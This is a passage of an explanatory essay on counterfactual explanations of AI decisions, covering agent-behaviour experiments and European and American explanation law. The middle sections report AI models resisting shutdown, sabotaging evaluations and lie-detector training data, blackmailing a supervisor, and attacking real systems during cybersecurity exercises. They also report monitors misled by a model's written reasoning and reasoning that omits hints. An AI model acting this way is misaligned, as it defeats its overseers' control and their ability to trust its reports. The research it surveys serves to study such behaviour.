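If models fail because their training doesn't reward self-prediction, researchers can add that reward. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for surprising behaviour in real conversations, then edits the prompt and reruns the model many times to see what the behaviour depends on. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the program renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

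The researchers turned such experiments into tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. They then trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, on questions about their own behaviour. Both became substantially better at predicting the effects of edits they had not seen in training, including edits to conversations from a different source. After training, they were about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that predicted their behaviour by reading the same conversations.

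Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that the trained models were introspecting. They trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on identical data about one of the two models, then repeated this with data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, reports a small advantage for self-explanation. The tests differ, though, and a model that explains itself may also be able to draw on its own written reasoning.

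Those yes-or-no questions supply the change, but a model writing a minimal-change explanation must propose one itself, and training worked less well for this. When the researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weak model readers but misled strong ones, because many of their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were wrong.

Gains from training can also be narrow. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method presented in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints inserted into the questions but only 2 points on more general questions. A model's behaviour can also shift while it is learning to explain itself, so the explanations it learns from may go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's explanations continued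 to match its changing behaviour when at least 70% of the training examples matched that behaviour, but their accuracy collapsed at 60% or less.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of an edit has little value in itself, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. The lender's reviewer has that access, so she can treat the model's explanation as a suggestion about what to test, as long as she also tests features that it leaves out. Explanations would be most useful where nobody can rerun the case, but false ones are also hardest to catch there.

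## Explaining an AI agent's conduct by changing one thing in its situation

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to send messages, edit files and run programs. When an agent misbehaves, its operators can ask it why, but its answer may be no more reliable than a model's guess about what income would have changed its decision. Investigators therefore change one sentence of the agent's instructions or one fact about its setting, rerun the episode many times with and without the change, and compare how often the misbehavior occurs.

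Investigators can also use minimal changes to explain an agent's behaviour, by changing one thing in its situation. The lender's rule always gives the same applicant the same score, but an agent can act differently each time it runs, so investigators compare how often it behaves a certain way with and without the change instead of looking for a flipped decision. They also choose the change themselves, usually to test a particular hypothesis.

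Suppose an agent ignores an order to stop in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 10 of 100 after someone adds a sentence to its instructions. Chance would hardly ever produce such a large gap, so the added sentence affected this model's behavior in this setting. But the agent's motive is still unknown. Similarly, an employee might stay at her desk when her manager sends everyone home, but leave when he adds that her report can wait. She may have misunderstood him at first, or she may have understood and been determined to finish the report. Both explanations predict that she leaves after the second remark.

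Changing one sentence can also change several things about an agent's situation. Telling an agent that it will be deleted, for example, raises the stakes and makes the situation sound more like a story. And an agent that behaves well in all of 1,000 runs could still misbehave up to about 3 times in 1,000, which would mean thousands of failures over millions of runs.

### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

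In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025), Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models prevented their own shutdown. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer it was running on would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction.

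Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allows the shutdown can't finish the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this objection in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of a similar set-up.

| Version | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an order to comply | 84% |
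| The same, plus a statement that this order comes first and how to follow it | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted Gemini as complying only if its next action triggered the shutdown. Pausing to save its answers counted as non-compliance, so the 7% can't be compared with Palisade's figures, which include only successful sabotage. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its work. The clarified instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini. They blamed ambiguous instructions, and thought the behaviour pointed to a risk of accidents more than to models with aims of their own.

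The instructions changed in two ways between the 84% and 100% results, specifying both which order came first and how to carry it out. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently as a way of accepting a shutdown, so some of its failures may have been mistaken attempts to comply.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if its task was unfinished. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a later paper by Palisade's researchers that tested thirteen models. An order to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 2% when it was told that the order took priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified wordings in its own set-up, and they worked less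 well than the wordings it had written itself. Evidently, two instructions that seem equally clear to a person can affect a model differently.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a general survival motive, and agreed that a drive to finish the task explained much of the resistance. They also pointed out that investigators can find a wording that eliminates almost any behaviour, but that finding one doesn't explain when the behaviour will occur.

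Threats had different effects in the two teams' experiments, perhaps because the teams made them under different conditions. Palisade Research warned models that were still resisting shutdown that they would "never run again" afterward, and resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. Google DeepMind threatened replacement only after clear instructions had eliminated the resistance, and the threat had no effect. A weak preference for survival could explain both results if it affects behavior only when instructions are unclear.

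A commenter on Google DeepMind's post made a related objection. A model might reason that it can't finish a task if someone turns it off, but still give explicit orders more weight. Clear orders would then stop the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it, and the behaviour could return wherever nobody had given such an order. One of the researchers answered that the goal of finishing this particular task explains all the results without any general tendency towards self-preservation, though he did not claim to have ruled one out.

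| Result | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions ended resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini | A survival drive that overrides clear orders in this setting | Confusion about priorities, a drive to finish the task, or a weak preference for survival |
| These models always complied once the task was done | A tendency to resist every shutdown | The same three explanations |
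| The threat of replacement had no effect under clear instructions | A survival drive that a threat makes stronger than clear orders | A preference that appears only when orders are unclear, or disbelief in the threat |
| The "never run again" warning increased resistance | Confusion about priorities as the whole explanation | A preference for survival, playing a part in a story, or taking the warning as a hint to stay on |
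| Some models resisted despite an explicit order of priority | The idea that any clear statement of priority is enough | A strong drive to finish, or poor instruction-following |

In all these experiments, the model's goal came from the prompt. As *ShutdownMod* (2026) points out, such tests don't show how an agent would respond to a shutdown while pursuing a goal it had acquired in training.

### Changing who bears the cost

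If investigators suspect that an agent is protecting itself, they can give it the same decision and change who would suffer from it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SurvAIval*, as part of a study of 15 models in which a simulated person handed the agent a decision about its own future. They defined self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason.

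In one pair of scenarios, the agent took a short knowledge test. It gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would get it replaced and deleted, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. In another pair, the agent labelled transcripts to train a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor the agent, and in 7% when the detector would monitor someone else.

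Other pairs show how easily a single version could mislead. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of runs when it would remove the agent. An investigator who saw only this figure might blame self-preservation, but the agents resisted in 64% of runs when the cut would remove an ordinary tool. A coding agent that had to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but it resisted in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

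Zhang and colleagues also took 12 scenarios with eight pressures towards self-preservation and lowered one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. Giving agents less freedom, or making the work less likely to fail without them, roughly halved the cases that cited the task and left those that cited the agent's fate unchanged. The stated reasons therefore predicted which changes would matter. These results are better evidence than the stated reasons alone, though Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish the agents' actual motives from them.

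These are averages over all 15 models. Lowering any one pressure hardly changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior, which could mean that none of the pressures mattered or that several were each enough to produce it.

### Planting a cause to test what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble. Researchers can test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

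Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often didn't acknowledge the hints that had changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a Stanford professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the answer before in 35.5%.

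These figures don't show that newer models are more open than those Chen and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement all contributed to that score. Classifying the same cases with a different automatic method raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An overseer who sees only the final answers, as the user does, would miss most of these influences.

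Reasoning that leaves out a hint can still be true in other respects. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test may detect an incomplete explanation rather than an unfaithful one, because any short account in words has to leave out much of what happens inside a model. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggests that written reasoning may still contain enough information to monitor models in practice. But the omission is serious if the overseer needed to know about the hint, just as the compliance officer needed to know about postcodes but never saw one in the lender's letters.

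Agents receive much of their information through tools, and their reasoning is less informative when they do. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The evidence appeared in identical words in either the user's message or a tool's output. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention, because a model can mention a preference without writing that it will act on it.

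All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

### Whether the agent treats the situation as a test

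An edit to an agent's situation may change its conduct by making the situation look more or less like a test. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. Among the smaller number of non-compliant runs with an advance warning, the figure was 89%. A model that treats getting round the notice as its task has a reason unrelated to survival for doing so.

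Researchers often look for the effect of a model's beliefs by sorting runs according to what the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The researchers hadn't changed what the model believed, so whatever led it to write that the situation was real could also have made blackmail more likely.

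Testing whether an agent's belief that it is being evaluated affects its conduct requires changing that belief. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. They conclude that awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main cause. But two of the three models whose reasoning they saved already called almost every episode a test, so telling those models may not have changed what they believed.

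### Claude models that reached the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

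In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. This time its researchers had rerun parts of the first three incidents with the evidence changed. They cut each record at an important moment, edited the text just before the cut, and let the model continue.

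| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Wrote far more often that it might be real, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by its original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
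| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company name instead of the real one | Backed off in 0% of reruns instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% |

Mythos 5 had uploaded harmful software to a public repository. In reruns from just before it committed to that plan, adding signs that the system was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. If it had proceeded only because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it more cautious.

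The model's belief may still have mattered, since the plain statement stopped the upload. The model may have proceeded whenever it could still doubt that the target was real. In 22% of reruns with the plain statement, it looked for a simulated place to upload the software instead.

Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, so further evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The internal model did respond to evidence that the target was real, but its original run could have given too favourable an impression. In that run it recognised a real company and stopped, yet when rerun from that moment it backed off only 5.5% of the time.

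In the experiments with that model, inserting a neutral statement into its reasoning as a comparison raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so a small part of the rise to 100% may have come from the interruption itself. A statement's position also matters. A reminder about the limits of the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

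Anthropic concluded that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that they read evidence in ways that justified carrying on. To test Mythos 5 for this bias, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but the comparison is inexact because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the model during the incident. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model misled itself or misreported what it had worked out. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements did not match its internal state.

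The reruns start from records that already contain hours of misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. Full simulations avoid this problem, but the model may recognize that they are fake. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly.

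Anthropic also varied what an overseer could see. One of its automated monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts for sabotage and recklessness, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the messages and tool use, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the actions as harmless. Without the reasoning, however, the monitor would have missed the internal model's attack, which it caught only because that model had written about the harm.

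## What the law asks an explanation to do

Unlike Anthropic, which could rerun its models' misconduct with one fact changed, a refused applicant can't rerun the lender's system, so she depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her. The leading European ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered on 27 February 2025. In one paragraph, the Court appears to recommend explanations much like the lender's letter, but the rest of the judgment requires more than the letter contains.

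### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. But that score indicated very good credit, so it could hardly have been the one that led to the refusal.

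CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, but in 2019 the court ruled that the firm had not told CK enough. The firm disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling. CK challenged that decision in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the firm should disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

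The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Lawyers still disputed in 2017 whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice has since held that it does. The Court also held that the explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation's main purpose is to let the person give their side and contest the decision, so they must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough by itself, because most people could not follow either.

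The word "actually" means that an explanation must legally be faithful to the method used. If Dun & Bradstreet assessed CK by some method other than equal weighting, it had to explain that method.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't dictate in advance that trade secrets always come first. An official may therefore see the lender's whole rule, including the postcode penalty, while the applicant sees only a summary.

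### Whether one change would be enough

On profiling like CK's, the Court wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation would resemble the lender's letter. In *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, Langenbucher takes the Court's statement as a sign that counterfactual explanations might be useful. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) had already called them well suited to the GDPR, arguing that official guidance required explanations of specific decisions. That argument is weak because an explanation can address a specific decision and still leave out most of what went into it.

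The Court offered its suggestion as one possibility and left the choice to the national court. It didn't mention the *smallest* variation or imply that a single variation would be enough. If one were enough, a lender could choose which of an applicant's data to tell her about, because the lender decides how to measure the size of a change.

If our lender operated in the EU, its letter about an income of £38,000 would probably fail to meet the legal requirement, because the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had also used her debts and postcode. A letter listing all three changes that would have secured the loan would come much closer, because it would identify all the data and show how much each item would have had to change.

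Even a list like that can leave out an important factor. The second applicant, who earns £20,000, owes £20,000 and lives in a flagged postcode, scored −40. She would have got the loan with an income of £60,000 or with no debts, but changing only her postcode to an unflagged one would not have been enough. A list of single changes that lead to approval would therefore omit her postcode, although it lowered her score by 20 points.

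Whether the lender must tell her about it may depend on what counts as a "different result", which the judgment doesn't settle. If the result is the refusal, a different postcode wouldn't have changed it. But the Court's example of a result is a credit profile, and on that reading the lender would have to tell her that an unflagged postcode would have raised her score to −20. This reading fits the purpose of the right better, because she can't object to the use of her postcode if she doesn't know about it.

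General information about the model is probably not enough either. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court had earlier accepted that companies need to disclose only the weights a system gives to factors overall, not the reasons for one person's result. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 ruling, which gives people a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. Overall weights explain only the mechanism, and a minimal change explains only part of the result.

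### Applicants and overseers under European law

The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions. The Court interpreted this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Two newer laws add further duties.

| Provision | Whom it serves | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
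|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to fully automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | Application date of 20 November 2026, as adopted |
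| AI Act, Article 86 | People adversely affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision | Practical effect from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers of high-risk systems | A design that lets them understand, interpret and override the system | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |

The European Parliament (2026) voted in June to postpone the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, and the law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Article 86 right to an explanation follows the same timetable in practice, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

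Article 86 may matter less to loan applicants than to people like Kenji, the rejected job applicant. It applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it in credit scoring. A court could still apply Article 86 to anything the directive leaves out.

The directive also requires lenders to base an assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. A penalty for living in a particular postcode might well break this rule, but an applicant who received only the letter about income would have no reason to raise the issue.

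Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system's provider to build it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't entitle them to an explanation of each case.

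Minimal-change explanations could help a reviewer interpret an output if she can choose which feature to change and rerun the case. Finished letters about income would do little to help her notice abnormal behaviour in the system. The experiments haven't settled whether minimal-change explanations increase overreliance, so a provider can't assume that adding them will help it comply with Article 14.

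Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, compared what several areas of European law require, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area calls for different properties in an explanation and that existing methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) does something similar for the AI Act alone. A legal expert sorted the Act's duties by whom they address and what needs explaining. The researchers then worked out whether each duty makes faithfulness, robustness and low complexity mandatory or desirable, or leaves them unspecified, and ranked explanation methods accordingly. A method that suits an applicant may be a poor choice for her lender's compliance officer, so it makes sense to rank methods separately for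 each duty. But a high rank only shows that a method has suitable properties in general, and the lender can still use it to generate a letter that omits the postcode.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its credit law has long required lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, those reasons must be specific. Regulation B also requires them to be the principal reasons, and under its official commentary, a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

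The commentary describes two acceptable ways to find them. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose that applicants who only just pass with our lender earn £30,000 and owe £13,000 on average, and that one in five lives in a flagged postcode.

| Factor | Our applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
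|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32 | 40 | 30 |
| Debts | −18 | −16 | −26 |
| Postcode | −20 | −5 | −4 |
| Total | −6 | 19 | 0 |

She lost the most points on her postcode when compared with all applicants. Compared with people who just passed, she did better on income and debts but lost 16 points on her postcode, so postcode is the only principal reason. The lender named income in its letter, although she scored higher on income than the typical person who just passed.

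The two answers differ because the principal reasons depend on how many points she lost on each factor relative to other people, while the smallest change depends on the 6 points she still needed and on how the lender measures the size of a change.

The American notice is the less useful of the two as advice to the applicant. The commentary doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice that named only the postcode would not tell her that another £6,000 of income would have been enough. The notice is more useful to a compliance officer, who would see the postcode again and again if she counted the reasons in a large batch of notices.

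In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, interpreted the law to mean that lenders can't excuse themselves by claiming a model is too complicated to explain. The Bureau withdrew those circulars on 12 May 2025, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, the statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons. They no longer have that guidance on what to do when their own staff can't readily identify those reasons. Some states go beyond credit. A Colorado law re-enacted in May 2026 will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

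### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski argues that technical explanations, including counterfactual ones, can't fulfil the right to an explanation by themselves. Nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling by describing what happened in the judge's brain, and a judge who relies on an expert's opinion can't simply report that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons. He wants a justification that sets out the facts, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument leading from them to the decision.

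This would force our lender to defend its rule by showing why it was entitled to refuse someone with the applicant's finances. In the letter about income, the lender took the rule for granted and told her how she could have satisfied it. Górski also cites European guidance that companies should state which categories of data they use and why those categories are relevant. If the lender followed it, the applicant would learn about the postcode penalty and could dispute the lender's reasons for it.

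But a justification can also be unfaithful. Górski bases his proposal on the observation that people often reach decisions in one way and defend them in another. An overseer needs to detect that difference. The lender could argue that £32,000 is a modest income for someone who owes £9,000, and never mention that the applicant would have got the loan at another address. That argument might satisfy both her and the reviewer. Górski suggests that language models could write such justifications, with a set of logical rules to keep them accurate, but acknowledges that a model can produce a justification that is convincing and false.

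The Court of Justice partly protects against this by requiring an explanation to give the principles *actually* applied. A justification that starts from a complete account of the data and the rule would give an applicant more usable information than any list of changes. A justification without that account could be more misleading than the lender's letter, which at least contains a figure that someone can check.

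### Reviewers who know only what the system tells them

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when no person plays a real part, so a lender might try to avoid them by adding a reviewer. UK law makes a similar distinction. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, considers hiring decisions to be outside the rules if people make the final choice about every candidate, including those with low scores. It adds that helping to design the model doesn't count.

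In September 2026 the British Parliament published the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which criticises AI systems for being so opaque that it is unclear why they produce their results. The committee states that a person's mere presence is "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). According to Crick, it wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they also need the authority and time to act on that view.

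The committee's standard is hard to meet for anyone who reviews decisions by reading explanations. Our lender's reviewer may be diligent and free to overrule the system, but if she sees only a score and a letter about income, everything she knows about the case comes from the system. She would need the applicant's file, the lender's rule or a way to rerun the case with different details to form an independent view.

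The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues found that explanations can lead people to follow advice more often without deciding better. By the EDPS test, such explanations contribute nothing to oversight. The test is also hard to meet. Green, cited by Crick, reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they often depend on people doing things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

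The committee also called for an AI bill and a new regulator, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline for responding passed without any commitments. Until the law is clearer, a lender can claim that its reviewer's approval of each refusal counts as meaningful involvement. If a court agreed, the applicant could lose protections that apply only to automated decisions, even though the reviewer knew no more about the postcode penalty than she did.

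## Other ways to explain a decision and whether they help overseers

The lender could give its reviewer a better explanation than a letter about income. Researchers have proposed several explanations that add to a minimal change or replace it. Each deals with a particular weakness, but none deals with all of them. For instance, a note about correlation can correct readers' beliefs about the world but would not reveal the postcode penalty. Most of these proposals have had little testing with people, and the participants were usually students or online volunteers, not professional overseers.

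### Several changes, or a change with a guarantee

The simplest remedy for omission is to list several changes that differ from one another. Our lender's letter would then mention income, debts and postcode. But *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) warns that a longer list may confuse readers who know little about machine learning or lending, and presents an interface that helps people compare the examples. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who explored several changes to a loan application understood the system better than people who saw one, both in tests and by their own account.

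Even a varied list will omit the postcode if the lender bars its program from changing it.

Another remedy is to pair the minimal change with a sufficient set, so the reader learns both what guaranteed the refusal and what would have prevented it. For our applicant, the sufficient set is her income, debts and postcode together, because changing any one of them could have secured the loan. A lender required to state this set could not leave out her postcode.

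It could leave out the postcode of the second applicant, who scores −40, because her income and debts guarantee a refusal at any address.

A sufficient set of exact values describes only one person, so it is of limited use to a reviewer. The Anchors method produces rules that cover a group, and reports how often each rule holds and how many cases it covers. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, give an example from a model that predicts people's incomes. If someone has never married and is under 28, the model predicts an income below $50,000 in 97% of cases, and the rule covers 15% of people. A rule for our lender might be that it refuses anyone in a flagged postcode who owes at least £9,000 and earns less than £38,000. The reviewer would see that the rule includes postcode, but she would still have to ask what the lender would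 decide for the same people at other addresses.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested contrastive rules, which come close to this pairing. The rules helped people name the deciding factor but did not significantly improve their predictions.

### An equation with a stated error

White and d'Avila Garcez designed CLEAR to show the general relation between features and the decision, which a single change does not show. The program first changes one feature at a time, in small steps, until the decision flips. It then generates 50,000 artificial cases, runs them through the model, and selects about 200 that lie between the person's case and the nearest points across the decision boundary. It fits an equation to these cases and uses it to calculate where each flip should occur. CLEAR reports the difference between the calculated flip and the real one as its error.

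In one example, a network predicted that a patient had diabetes. According to the equation, the prediction would change if her glucose fell by 0.512 on a standardised scale. The fall actually needed was 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

White and d'Avila Garcez counted an estimate as faithful if its error was below 0.25. They compared CLEAR with LIME, which doesn't check its equations against real changes in the model's decision, though they acknowledge that LIME wasn't designed for this purpose.

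| Data | Faithful estimates, CLEAR | Faithful estimates, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 99.8% | 30% |
| Breast cancer | 81% | 14% |
| Census incomes | 80% | 26% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 20% |
| Credit card defaults | 55% | 12% |

CLEAR did worst on the data most like our lender's, where almost half its estimates missed the limit, but an overseer would at least know this. The usual measures of fit can be high despite such errors. In one experiment with the census data, the equations accounted for 97% of the variation in the model's output and matched 98% of its decisions, yet only 59% of the estimated flips were faithful.

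Greater accuracy requires longer equations. When White and d'Avila Garcez raised the maximum number of terms from 8 to 14 in a simpler version of CLEAR, the share of faithful estimates for census incomes rose from 35% to 80%. Explaining 100 cases took between 40 and 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. The researchers did not test whether people could understand the equations.

A developer could use such an equation to find faults in the model. White and d'Avila Garcez point out that a term in the equation may contradict what experts know about the field, which is a reason to distrust the prediction. An equation for our lender would contain a 20-point deduction for the postcode, which a reviewer could recognize as suspicious without knowing much mathematics.

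### Statements about what makes no difference

A semifactual explanation describes a change that would not have altered the decision, usually worded as "even if". *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter kind, the alterfactual explanation, which changes the irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the case at the same distance from the decision boundary.

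In their example, the minimal change for a credit decision involves only income. They argue that if the lender could add that the decision would be the same whatever the person's skin colour, the reader would know that the system was fair in this respect.

That argument depends on the distance condition. Our lender would have refused the second applicant even without the postcode flag, but this is only a semifactual, because removing the flag would have moved her from −40 to −20, closer to approval. Both kinds of explanation can use the same words, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether a feature was irrelevant or just not enough to change the outcome. An alterfactual also describes only one case, and a feature that is irrelevant in that case may matter in another.

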